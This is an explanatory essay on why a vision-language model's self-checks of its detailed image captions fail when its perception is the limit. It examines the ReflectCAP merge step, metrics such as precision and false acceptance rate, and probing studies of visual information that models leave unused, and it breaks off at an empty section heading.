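# Self-verification in the merge step: why a model's own checks fail when its perception is the bottleneck

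## Image-reading models, detailed captions and what a check is

A vision-language model takes images and text and writes text. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, extract figures from scanned documents and write captions. A caption can now run to several paragraphs, describing the objects in a scene, their colours, materials and positions, and the text on background signs. Blind and partially sighted people can use these detailed captions to learn what is in front of them, and developers use the captions to train image generators.

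Long captions also contain mistakes, and a common remedy is to have the model check its own work. *ReflectCAP* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the model draft two captions of the same image and then combine them, with the image as a reference. The call that combines the drafts is the merge step. A check inside it is a form of self-verification, because the model judges whether its own statements are true. How well this can work depends on what the model can make out in the image.

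### From pixels to text

A language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. An image has to be converted into the same form. In most vision-language models, a vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch, taking the rest of the image into account. A much smaller component, the projector, then converts these lists into the format of the language model's own tokens. The converted lists are called visual tokens.

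*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, reduces an image to 256 visual tokens. The encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The model then averages neighbouring patches to produce a 16 × 16 grid, so each token passed to the language model covers 56 × 56 pixels. If the original photograph measured 4,000 pixels on a side, each token covers 250 × 250 of its pixels, an area large enough to contain a number plate or a face in a crowd. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the fixed resolution can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. Gemma 3 has an optional mode that cuts a large picture into crops and encodes each one separately.

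Newer models use more tokens per image, but the number is still limited. Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers gives a limit of 4,784 visual tokens for its recent Claude models, one for each block of 28 × 28 pixels, and the system shrinks any larger image to fit. Gemma 4 can run with a limit from 70 to 1,120. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), lowering the limit from 1,120 to 280 reduces the 31-billion-parameter model's score by about one point on MMMU Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures (76.9 to 75.8), but by more than nine on InfographicVQA, where the answer is often in small print (92.0 to 82.8). The 12-billion-parameter version, which has no separate encoder and feeds lightly processed patches straight to the language model, loses almost thirty points on InfographicVQA.

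What the tokens hold depends on training as well as on their number, since 256 long lists of numbers could in principle hold a great deal. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, point out that developers commonly train encoders to match images with texts. They hypothesise that whatever is easy to put into words (a cat, a table, the rough layout) survives the conversion to tokens, while exact geometry and fine strokes tend to be lost. Part of their argument holds however the encoder is trained. If two different pictures produce the same visual tokens, the language model has no basis for answering differently about them, so when the right answers differ it must be wrong about at least one. Near-identical tokens cause a milder form of the same problem. A model's perceptual capacity is the range of details it can reliably tell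 apart in its input, however it is asked about them.

Once the visual tokens are in place, the model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given three inputs:

p(next token | visual tokens, instruction, text so far)

The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats, so the text already written influences each new word. A caption that has mentioned a laid table and plates makes "forks" a likely next word, whether or not the photograph contains any. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, suspect that this influence grows with the length of the text, so that late sentences in a long caption depend more on earlier sentences than on the image.

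### Scoring a caption

To score a caption, researchers first break it into claims (often called "atomic propositions"), small statements that can each be true or false of the image. Lee and colleagues, for example, split "A house has a red roof and a chimney" into one claim about the roof and one about the chimney. A hallucination is a claim that the image does not support, and an omission is a detail that the caption should mention but doesn't. Min and colleagues give the example of a caption that says two people are sitting when the image shows three, which is a hallucination, and one that leaves out a wooden railing in the foreground, which is an omission.

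Take an invented photograph and this caption of it: "A white house with a red roof and a chimney stands behind a wooden fence. A brown dog lies on the steps. Two people sit on a bench, next to a blue bicycle." It contains ten claims:

- the house is white, its roof is red, it has a chimney, and a wooden fence stands in front of it
- a dog lies on the steps, and the dog is brown
- people sit on a bench, and there are two of them
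- a bicycle stands next to the bench, and it is blue

Suppose three people are sitting there and the bicycle is green, so eight of the ten claims are true. Suppose also that a careful human observer lists sixteen details worth mentioning: the eight that the caption gets right, the correct number of people, the correct colour of the bicycle, and six more that the caption omits, such as the house number and an open window upstairs.

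Precision is the share of claims that are true, here 8/10 or 80%. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of the relevant details that the caption contains, here 8/16 or 50%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 ≈ 62%

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a caption that makes only a few safe claims cannot score well. A caption with a single true claim about this photograph would have a precision of 100%, a coverage of 6% and an F1 of 12%.

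However, captions with different numbers of errors can have the same F1. Deleting the two false claims raises precision to 100% and leaves coverage at 50%, for an F1 of 67%. Keeping them and adding four more claims, two true and two false, lowers precision to 71% and raises coverage to 63%, which also gives an F1 of 67%. The first caption has no errors and the second has four, so a claim of progress on F1 needs to include precision and coverage.

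Counting is less straightforward in real evaluations. Lee and colleagues have a strong model, GPT-4o, split the caption into claims and judge each one against both the image and a human-written description. They measure coverage with multiple-choice questions about the image, which a model must answer from the caption alone. On that kind of test, Min and colleagues report precision of 83.6% and coverage of 68.1% for plain captions by GPT-4.1-mini, and precision of 64.1% and coverage of 54.9% for those by a small open model, InternVL3.5-4B.

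### Scoring a checker

A checker receives a claim or an answer and either accepts or rejects it. Since the claim is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes. With the caption above, a checker could correctly accept the brown dog and correctly reject the blue bicycle. It could also accept the two people on the bench, a false acceptance that leaves a hallucination in the text. Or it could reject the chimney, a false rejection that reduces coverage.

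The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong claims that the checker passes as correct. (Papers that treat acceptance as the "positive" verdict call it the false positive rate.) On its own it is easy to bring down, since a checker that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. Balanced accuracy closes that loophole by giving equal weight to both kinds of claim:

balanced accuracy = (share of right claims accepted + share of wrong claims rejected) / 2

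Accepting everything gives 50%, and so do rejecting everything and tossing a coin. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, behaves very differently when most answers are right. Here are two checkers at work on 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong:

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy |
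|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Catches most errors | 72 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The first checker does no checking, yet its accuracy is ten points higher. For captions, the accuracy of a checker that accepts everything equals the precision of the draft, so on the GPT-4.1-mini captions it would be right 83.6% of the time. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) accounts for this by subtracting the score of the best constant verdict from a checker's accuracy. When 10% of candidates are wrong, a checker therefore gets credit only for accuracy above 90%.

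Checkers of nearly this kind exist. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had language models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With rates of exactly 96% and 25%, accuracy on the 90-to-10 mix above would be about 89%, and balanced accuracy about 60%.

Ordinary accuracy can also lead a developer to choose the worse of two checkers. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two checkers on 1,000 model responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first missed 24% of the violations and the second missed 43%. The second still had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless responses. The first had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%.

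Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake, but they are not equally bad for a medical image. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-verification on medical images, therefore reports the false acceptance rate alongside balanced accuracy.

### Misreading and misreasoning

A model can make perception errors or reasoning errors when it answers a question about an image. Suppose it has to add the prices of two items on a photographed menu, soup at 8 and fish at 15. If it misreads the 8 as a 3 and answers 18, it has made a perception error, since its addition is correct. If it reads both prices correctly but answers 22, it has made a reasoning error. A prompt in *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) lists five kinds of perception error: the wrong object, a wrong attribute such as colour or size, a wrong spatial relation, a wrong count and misread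 text.

Many failures involve both perception and reasoning errors. *Seeing with You* (2026) labels a mistake as a perception error whenever a misreading caused it, even if the reasoning also fails afterwards. This is sensible for tracing causes, but it makes the perception category larger than if it included only pure misreadings.

Experiments can separate the two by taking the image away. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use what they call a blindfolded reasoner. The vision-language model writes down what it finds in the image, and a strong text-only model then tries to answer the question from those notes. If it succeeds, the notes contained enough information to answer the question. If it fails, the notes are the most likely cause, though the text-only model sometimes makes mistakes too.

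*Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) replaces the diagrams in one set of geometry problems with human descriptions, which raises the average accuracy of five models from 46.9% to 73.2%. The paper separates identifying what a diagram contains from deriving an answer from it, and counts recognising the depicted principle as identification. Its "perception" therefore covers more than reading labels and colours.

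Most claims in a caption, such as "The bicycle is blue", only report what the model perceived in the image. They need hardly any reasoning, so a caption checker mostly looks for perception errors.

### Why people expect checking to be easier than solving

The usual argument for self-verification is that checking an answer takes less work than finding it. Solving x³ + 2x = 33 takes a formula or some trial and error, but checking x = 3 only requires substituting it to get 27 + 6 = 33. Substituting x = 4 gives 72, which shows that it is wrong. Substitution is also a different operation from solving, so a mistake made in solving has no particular reason to happen again during the check.

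The P versus NP question in computer science is a general version of this idea. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and most experts expect the answer to be no. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this computational gap from a factual one, which resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. When they trained language models on invented facts, the models could correctly judge a statement of a fact before they could produce the fact.

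*Hard2Verify* (2025) also provides evidence, from hard mathematics. Three models judged the individual steps of their own solutions, and each model's share of accurate judgements was higher than its share of correct steps. The two shares would have been equal if the model had accepted every step, so each model must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones, a real but modest improvement over accepting everything.

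None of this carries over automatically to images. The appendix to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that the difficulty of checking an answer, compared with producing one, depends on the task. If only one answer is correct, anyone who can solve the problem can check a proposed answer by solving it once and comparing. But when many answers are correct, as with captions, producing one can be easier than judging an arbitrary candidate. A caption writer can describe only what is obvious in the image, while a checker has to judge every claim it receives, including those about details that are hard to see.

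To check the claim that an apartment block in a photograph has 14 windows, a model has to find the windows and count them again, because there is nothing to substitute the 14 into. This repeats the original task. The model can compare its new count with the 14, but Jin and colleagues make the general point that a proposed answer supplies a hypothesis and not necessarily the visual evidence to test it. Anthropic warns developers that Claude's counts may be imprecise, especially with large numbers of small objects. If the building has 15 windows but two in shadow blur into one in the visual tokens, a model that counted 14 the first time will probably count 14 again and accept the claim.

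## How the merge step works and where its check fails

ReflectCAP, which Min and colleagues published at the computer-vision conference ECCV in September 2026, is a method for making captions more detailed without adding errors. It has two phases. The first runs once per model and produces a short list of the model's typical mistakes. The second uses that list to caption new images and ends with the merge step.

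### Notes from thirty human captions

The first phase needs 30 images with human-written captions. The model describes each image in response to a plain prompt. The same model then compares its description with the image and the human caption, and lists its errors and omissions. It condenses these lists into at most ten notes, five on errors to avoid and five on details to include. Min and colleagues give the examples of a note not to infer ambiguous colours and a note to mention structural supports and railings.

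The human captions are the only outside information in the procedure, and for a new image they provide only general advice. The ten notes can include advice against counting windows, but not the number of windows in a building that nobody has captioned. Better notes made little difference. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote them for six open models, F1 rose by 1.3 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, and the other five improved marginally or got slightly worse. F1 also levelled off at about 30 example images and dipped at 100, where the notes had become more generic.

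A model can follow an avoid note without seeing any better, by saying less about the things it tends to get wrong. Avoid notes sometimes do more than this, as in one example where they led GPT-4.1-mini to correct a count of six windows to five. An include note is riskier, because following one means describing things the model usually leaves out. The note helps if the model left them out because they seemed unimportant, but if the model couldn't make them out, it may guess.

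### Three calls for each new image

In the second phase, the model runs three times on each image. The first call has the avoid notes in its prompt and produces a base caption. The second has the include notes, together with an instruction to describe only what is clearly visible, and produces a detail caption. The third call receives the image and both captions, and merges them under rules that amount to this:

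- Keep the base caption as it is, including its wording, counts, colours and positions.
- Take from the detail caption only objects or elements that the base caption does not mention.
- Verify each of these against the image before adding it.
- If the detail caption contains nothing new, return the base caption unchanged.

Take the invented photograph from the previous section, in which three people sit on a bench next to a green bicycle and an upstairs window of the house is open. Suppose the two captions make the following claims about it:

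| Base caption | Detail caption | Photograph | Merged caption under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Three people | Three people | Two people |
| Blue bicycle | Green bicycle | Green bicycle | Blue bicycle |
| No mention of the window | Open window upstairs | Open window | Open window, if the model accepts it |
| No mention of a cat | Cat on the windowsill | No cat | Cat, if the model wrongly accepts it |

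Only the window and the cat go through the check. The detail caption is right about the people and the bicycle, but the rules discard both corrections because the base caption already gives a number and a colour. Min and colleagues deliberately treat the base caption as the main source of truth, since the model wrote it under instructions to avoid its usual hallucinations.

The prompt asks only for the final caption, so the model doesn't list the new elements or write down its verdict on each one. Any checking has to happen as the model chooses each word of the merged caption. A reader can't tell from the result whether the model examined the windowsill and thought it saw a cat, or just copied the cat from the detail caption.

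All three calls also use the same view of the image. When Min and colleagues estimate the computation needed for the open models, they count the visual tokens only once per image because they assume the model stores and reuses its processing of them. The merge call therefore has more text to work from than the earlier calls, but the same visual input.

The merge step conflicts somewhat with the reasons for building ReflectCAP. Min and colleagues cite earlier studies in which vision-language models, asked to correct themselves without outside feedback, tended to confirm their errors. They add that every round of revision lengthens the text, which can make the model rely less on the image. Both concerns apply to the merge step, which asks the model to judge its own detail caption with two captions already in the prompt.

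### Results for eight models

Min and colleagues tested the method on IIW-400, a set of 400 images with very detailed human descriptions. Each model wrote its own notes and did its own merging. The table compares a plain request for a detailed description with the full procedure, in per cent:

| Model | Precision, plain → ReflectCAP | Coverage, plain → ReflectCAP | F1, plain → ReflectCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
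| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6 → 83.8 | 68.1 → 72.0 | 75.1 → 77.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.9 → 78.0 | 62.6 → 67.2 | 69.8 → 72.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 64.1 → 64.8 | 54.9 → 61.3 | 59.1 → 63.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.5 → 73.7 | 57.8 → 64.2 | 64.3 → 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.3 → 68.8 | 57.9 → 62.3 | 62.7 → 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.9 → 69.9 | 64.0 → 66.4 | 67.7 → 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.3 → 77.0 | 69.2 → 71.2 | 72.6 → 74.0 |
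| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.2 → 79.2 | 72.5 → 73.8 | 75.7 → 76.4 |

F1 rises for every model, and nearly all of the gain comes from coverage, which rises by 3.9 points on average. Average precision changes little. It falls for GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, stays the same for Qwen3-VL-32B, and rises by at most 1.2 points for the others.

Keeping precision constant while making captions more detailed is a respectable result, but the number of errors still grows. At 80% precision, a caption with 30 claims contains six false ones, and a caption with 40 claims contains eight. Thirty claims is a realistic length for these images. *A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 29.3 claims per caption for a different pipeline on IIW-400, of which 7.0 are false even though that pipeline checks every claim.

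Min and colleagues measured the precision of the base captions separately and found that the avoid notes worked especially well for the two GPT models. GPT-4.1-nano's base captions were therefore more precise than its plain captions, while its merged captions were slightly less precise. If the model left the base caption alone, as the rules require, the drop must come from the additions. This suggests that the claims that passed the check were less reliable than the base claims, which never went through it. As an invented example, suppose the base caption had 30 claims at 80% precision and the merged caption had 40 at 78%. Then 24 claims were true before the merge and about 31 after it, so only about seven of the ten added claims were true.

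The same reasoning doesn't work for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The avoid notes had little effect or lowered precision in the Qwen2.5-VL family, so some of the two-point loss may have been there before the merge.

Additions are predictably the weak spot of a merge step that adds only details, because details are more likely to be wrong than general statements about the scene. In *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test collection for hallucination detectors, the first sentence of a model-written caption is less likely to contain an error than the second, third or fourth. Opening sentences tend to summarise the scene, while later ones supply the details, where most errors occur.

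Opening sentences tend to summarise the scene, while later ones supply the details, where most errors occur. A merge step that adds only details is therefore adding the kind of claim that is more likely to be wrong.

ReflectCAP does better on a second benchmark, CapArena-Auto. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is also one of the eight models tested. It compares captions of 600 images with those of three fixed reference models, and the score is the average margin of wins over losses, from −100 to 100. ReflectCAP raises the score by an average of 31.2 points for the two GPT models and 21.9 for the six open ones. Scores rose even for the two models that lost precision, from 21.2 to 51.3 for GPT-4.1-nano and from 5.7 to 25.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. CapMAS, a pipeline that deletes claims that fail a check, raised GPT-4.1-nano's precision to 83.1% but lowered its CapArena score to −14.7. The judge seems to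 reward extra detail much more than it penalizes extra errors, so a high score is weak evidence that the merge step keeps false claims out.

### The escargot and the goat

Two captions by Qwen3-VL-8B show a good merge and a bad one. The first image shows baked escargot. In its plain caption, the model wrote that each dish had nine circular indentations and held a custard-like substance. With the avoid notes, it identified the food correctly and gave no count. The merge then added two correct details from the detail caption, shadows from overhead lighting on the table and a fork and knife beside the lower ramekin.

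The second image shows a goat and a chicken. The plain caption gave the goat a star-shaped patch and had its body facing the wrong way. The avoid notes again removed these errors, but the merged caption also falsely places the chicken slightly higher than the goat's head. This claim came from the detail caption, and the model accepted it with the image in view.

Min and colleagues trace the cutlery and the height comparison to the same include note, which has the model confirm exact placement by reference to other objects. They say the model could perceive the cutlery but not the relative height of the animals. The note and the instruction to verify were worded the same way both times. A merge without a check would also have let all three additions through, so these examples don't show that the check ever removed anything.

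Min and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. First, the model has to verify the new details itself, which is not enough when it can't perceive them accurately. Second, the base caption may be wrong, and its errors stay in the final text because the merge keeps the base caption's version in every conflict. They suggest checking both captions with an external verifier, whose evidence does not come from the model that wrote the claim. An external check on the additions alone would catch the cat in the table above but leave the blue bicycle in place.

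### An unmeasured failure rate

The goat caption proves that the check can fail, but not how often it does. The closest experiment compares the full procedure with a single call that has both sets of notes in one prompt, on 100 of the images:

| Model | Precision, separate / combined | Coverage, separate / combined | F1, separate / combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.8 / 84.8 | 72.8 / 70.7 | 78.3 / 77.1 |
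| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 / 78.4 | 68.6 / 67.0 | 73.1 / 72.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.6 / 74.4 | 72.4 / 71.2 | 74.9 / 72.7 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 66.6 / 55.8 | 62.4 / 58.8 | 64.4 / 57.3 |

Separate calls give a higher F1 than a single call for all four models. For InternVL3.5-4B they also raise precision by almost 11 points, which Min and colleagues attribute to a small model struggling with too many instructions at once. But only the version with separate calls has two drafts, a protected base caption, a merge and a request to verify, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification. For the two GPT models, precision is practically the same in both versions, so there is no sign that the request to verify made their captions more accurate.

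Testing the check on its own would require labeling the new claims in the detail captions as true or false. The share of false claims that reach the merged caption is the merge step's false acceptance rate. Repeating the merge without the verification instruction would show whether the instruction has any effect, and repeating it without the image would show whether the model uses the image. Min and colleagues report none of these tests, so the false acceptance rate in ReflectCAP is unknown.

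### Merging without the image

Some merge steps don't use the image. In *What Makes for Good Image Captions?*, Chen, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) cut an image into four equal patches and have a vision-language model describe the whole image and each patch. They then prompt a text-only language model to combine the five captions and remove inaccuracies, although it has no access to the image.

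In one example, the caption of the whole image mentions a restaurant that is probably called "Asian Pearl Restaurant", and the caption of one patch reports a sign reading "Bright Pearl". The merged caption includes both names, as if there were two restaurants. The human description mentions only one restaurant, with the word "pearl" in its name. The merging model could not see the sign, so it could not tell which name was right, or even whether the two captions described the same place.

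Chen and colleagues also measured how many questions about an image a language model could answer from the caption alone. It answered 57.7% correctly from the whole-image caption, 59.1% from all five captions pasted together and 59.8% from the best merged version. Most of the gain came from having more captions. The merge added 0.7 points and made the text about a third shorter, which is useful editing but does not check whether the captions are correct.

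They also prove that merging can't increase the error, under certain assumptions. One of these is that the merged caption is a weighted average of the original captions, which gives

merged error = η × error of the whole-image caption + (1 − η) × average error of the patch captions

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds because, under the other assumptions, the patch captions have errors that are no larger on average. But if every caption contains the same error e, the merged error is ηe + (1 − η)e = e, and merging has achieved nothing. Averaging reduces only the errors that the captions don't share.

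The reliability of the merge therefore depends on where the captions come from. *One Reference or Many?* (2026) describes a text-only merge of five captions by different people. When the captions disagree, the merging model should prefer the detail with the most support, or the more specific phrasing. A majority is good evidence when five people have each looked at the photograph. But five drafts by one model may all repeat the same misreading, and preferring specific phrasing would then favour the riskier claims.

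### Sorting statements by agreement

Peng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Patch Matters*, use a merge step that treats agreement and disagreement differently. Their method divides an image into four overlapping regions, with an object detector to avoid cutting objects in half, and adds a fifth region around the main objects. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of each region. A text-only language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, then sorts the statements into three groups:

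- **Same:** at least two descriptions contain the statement.
- **Contradictory:** the descriptions disagree about the same object.
- **Unique:** only one description contains the statement.

The supplement to *Patch Matters* includes an example with three descriptions of an outdoor scene at sunset. All three mention a man in a dark suit under a tree, so that statement counts as the same. They contradict each other about the sky, which is clear in one, full of orange and pink in another, and mostly cloudy in the third. Only one mentions an orange glow over the landscape, so that statement is unique.

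Statements in the "same" group go straight onto a list of reliable content. For the other two groups, a separate model, BLIP-2, scores how well each statement matches the image. A unique statement must score above 0.3 to be added to the list. Of two contradictory statements, the method keeps the higher-scoring one if it also scores above 0.3. BLIP-2 is an external verifier because it did not write the captions.

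Merging drafts without the sorting and scoring made captions considerably less accurate than a single plain caption, and adding those steps brought the error rate slightly below the plain caption's. With GPT-4o as the captioner, 11.2% of sentences in the plain captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. This rose to 30.2% when drafts were merged without the sorting and scoring, and fell to 8.4% with them. For the older and weaker LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 52.5%, 81.7% and 49.5%.

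Peng and colleagues switched off the sorting and the scoring together, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to BLIP-2. Their measure also counts only objects that are absent from the image, so a wrong colour, a wrong number or an object at the wrong height would not affect it.

The method never checks statements in the "same" group against the image, although one model wrote all the descriptions. If that model misreads a sign the same way twice, the misreading counts as reliable, much as an error in ReflectCAP's base caption does. The model that then merges a region's descriptions works from text alone, and it receives the original descriptions along with the reliable list. Its prompt gives an example to imitate, in which the finished caption includes a stone pathway that appears in one description but not on the reliable list. The caption also includes adults chatting in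 the shade, whom none of the descriptions mention.

### Details that only one draft contains

A detail that appears in only one draft is the hardest case for any merge, and such details are often the reason for having more than one draft. Comparing the drafts can't show whether the detail is true. In Patch Matters, the descriptions of a region are repeated attempts at the same task, so a statement that appears only once is a little suspect, but it may also be a correct observation of something small. In ReflectCAP, a detail's absence from the base caption is even weaker evidence against it, because the detail caption is supposed to contain what the base caption leaves out.

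A text-only model can judge whether such a detail is plausible and whether it fits the rest of the description. That would catch a polar bear on the bench, but not a cat on the windowsill. To check more than plausibility, the checker needs the image and must be able to make out the detail. ReflectCAP uses the same model that wrote the claim. Patch Matters uses BLIP-2, which has different weaknesses but may be no better at judging the relative height of two animals. For that claim, an object detector that returned the positions of the chicken and the goat's head would reduce the check to comparing two numbers.

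## Details the model cannot see and details it sees but misreports

Qwen3-VL-8B could have placed the chicken "slightly higher" than the goat's head for two reasons. The visual tokens may not record the animals' heights precisely enough, in which case checking can't recover the missing information. Or the tokens may record the heights, but the model didn't use them because the preceding text made "slightly higher" the likelier phrase. In that case, a check might still recover the information. Min and colleagues blame perception, which is plausible, but the caption alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

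The encoder may drop a detail, the projector may lose it in the conversion to tokens, or the language model may never have learned to extract it from them. Which of these happened makes no difference to self-verification, because the checker has the same encoder, projector and language model as the writer.

### Finding out where a detail was lost

The simplest test is to ask the model about the detail on its own. If a model writes that there is a cat on the windowsill and then answers "no" to "Is there a cat on the windowsill?", it had information that it didn't use while writing. A "yes" is harder to interpret, since the model may be unable to see the windowsill, or the same expectation may have influenced both the description and the answer.

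Experimenters can also change the image. Cropping and enlarging a region gives it more visual tokens, so if the answer improves, the full view may have held too little detail. But cropping also removes the rest of the scene, which may have suggested the wrong answer. Masking the region tests whether the model was using that part of the image at all. *Perception Before Supervision* (2026) combines the two methods, defining a visual blind spot as a region where enlarging the crop changes the model's answer but suppressing the region in the full image barely does. The model can make out the detail in the enlarged crop but makes little use of the region when it answers from the full view.

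A more direct method is to look inside the model. For each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a known fact, such as the colour of an object, from these states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the fact, whether or not the model uses it. In *CueClash* (2026), for example, two models had to draw depth maps of a picture, and probes recovered far more depth information from their hidden states than the maps showed. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) trains separate probes on the vision encoder, on the image tokens inside the language model and on the question tokens to locate where a detail is lost.

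A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) probed the hidden states from which two models produce their answers. On one set of images, probes for which of two objects was closer did little better than chance, but probes of the same hidden states for the letter of the correct answer option reached 91.3% in one model and 85.3% in the other. The hidden states therefore contained the information, but in a form the first probes couldn't detect.

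### Blue bananas and three-legged ostriches

The clearest cases of unused information come from pictures that contradict a model's learned associations. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models 493 pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. Each model answered with the usual colour instead of the visible one for between 22 and 212 of the pictures.

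The models encoded the true colour even when they answered incorrectly. Probes could read it from early layers almost equally well for right and wrong answers, and the hidden states for a blue banana and a yellow one differed by about the same amount in both cases. The final-layer score for "blue" minus the score for "yellow" predicted the answer with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.20 for the strength of the earlier signal.

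Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested whether those earlier states affect the answer by copying hidden states from a run on the normal picture into a run on the altered one. This flipped 60% to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one, and nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. So the visual information influences the answer, but sometimes too weakly to determine it. Pushing the hidden states towards the visual evidence improved results by at most 3.8%, and in some set-ups made them worse. Using a larger model helped more. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 answered with the visible colour in 58% of cases, compared with 87% for the 26-billion-parameter version.

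Counting shows a similar pattern. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) paired normal pictures with copies edited to change a familiar count, for instance by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in the normal picture in 138 of 197 pairs. In 131 of those 138, it gave the same number for the edited picture.

Among the answers that gave the expected count instead of the true one, a probe assigned the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. In these cases the true count was available, but a later stage of the model overrode it. The remaining cases probably include some in which the model failed to see the extra leg, but the probes can't separate those from the others.

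Editing the picture raised the log-odds of the true count over the familiar one by only about 0.30 on average, which multiplies the odds by e^0.30, or about 1.35. A model that favoured "two" over "three" by 50 to 1 on the normal picture would still favour "two" by about 37 to 1 on the picture with a third leg.

The prompt affects how much visual information reaches the answer. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) found that, across ten models, internal information about positions influenced the answer only from the middle layers onward. Having the model reason in text first suppressed the immediate influence of this information in most models, whereas prompts that referred to the visual content preserved it. A check that starts with a paragraph of reasoning could therefore make less use of the image than a plain question would.

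These experiments need easily visible details and strong expectations to create a conflict between the two. The relative height of a goat and a chicken, by contrast, is a fine detail about which nobody has firm expectations. So although the banana and ostrich examples prove that models leave information unused, they are poor evidence of how often this happens in an ordinary caption.

Zhou and colleagues also blurred images in steps until object outlines had disappeared. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, about half of the answers stayed the same through every step, and more than 90% of those answers were correct. Evidently a model can often guess whether a scene contains a chair from very little visual detail, so a checker that does well on such questions may not have examined the image closely.

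### Asking a model about objects it has just described

Wang and Lai (2026) provide the best evidence for ordinary captions in *CLOSE*. They had models write long captions and then asked about each object separately: "Is there a *X* in this image?" The model saw the image but not the caption. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated in their captions, depending on the model and image collection.

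The models still answered "yes" for the other 38% to 56% of hallucinated objects, which is the false acceptance rate of the separate question. The probability behind each "yes" adds some information. If one picks a real object and a hallucinated one at random, the real one has the higher probability 90% to 95% of the time. But each model needs its own threshold. To reject 35% of all the objects mentioned, LLaVA-1.5-7B needs a threshold of 0.75 and Qwen3-VL-8B needs 0.9999, so a "yes" from Qwen3-VL-8B at 0.99 counts as a rejection. No threshold separates real objects from hallucinations completely, because the probabilities of the hallucinations that a model affirms overlap with those of real objects.

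Wang and Lai got better results by adding a scorer that reads the hidden state at the moment the model writes the object's name. The scorer learns without human labels, from signals such as how much the hidden state changes when a plain grey image replaces the photograph and how uncertain the model was about the word. It placed 68% to 82% of the hallucinations that the model confidently affirmed among the riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model also affirmed.

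I think the scorer detects words with weak support from the image, which is different from perceiving that the object is absent. Its results therefore don't establish that the model recognized these errors too.

 A model can hesitate over the word "cat" without having any clear view of the windowsill.

CLOSE applies both checks while the model is writing. When an object fails, the program goes back to the point before the word, bans it and lets the model continue. Wang and Lai set how large a share of object mentions the program should refuse. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 images, leaving out cases where the scoring program had miscounted:

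| Version | Hallucinated objects | Real objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 313 | 1,212 |
| Separate questions only, 20% refused | 84 | 1,165 |
| Questions and scorer, 20% refused | 67 | 1,173 |
| Questions and scorer, 35% refused | 14 | 1,027 |

Most of the improvement comes from the separate questions. However, removing nearly all the hallucinations also removes 15% of the real objects.

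Adding the written caption to the question made the check slightly worse, lowering the 90% to 95% figure by 0.6 to 2.7 points. In ReflectCAP the model has two captions in its input while it checks, but this result suggests they do only modest harm. The lack of a separate question about each new detail may matter more. CLOSE tests only whether objects are present, so it doesn't show whether separate questions would work as well for colours, numbers or relative heights.

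### Recognising a sound and naming it

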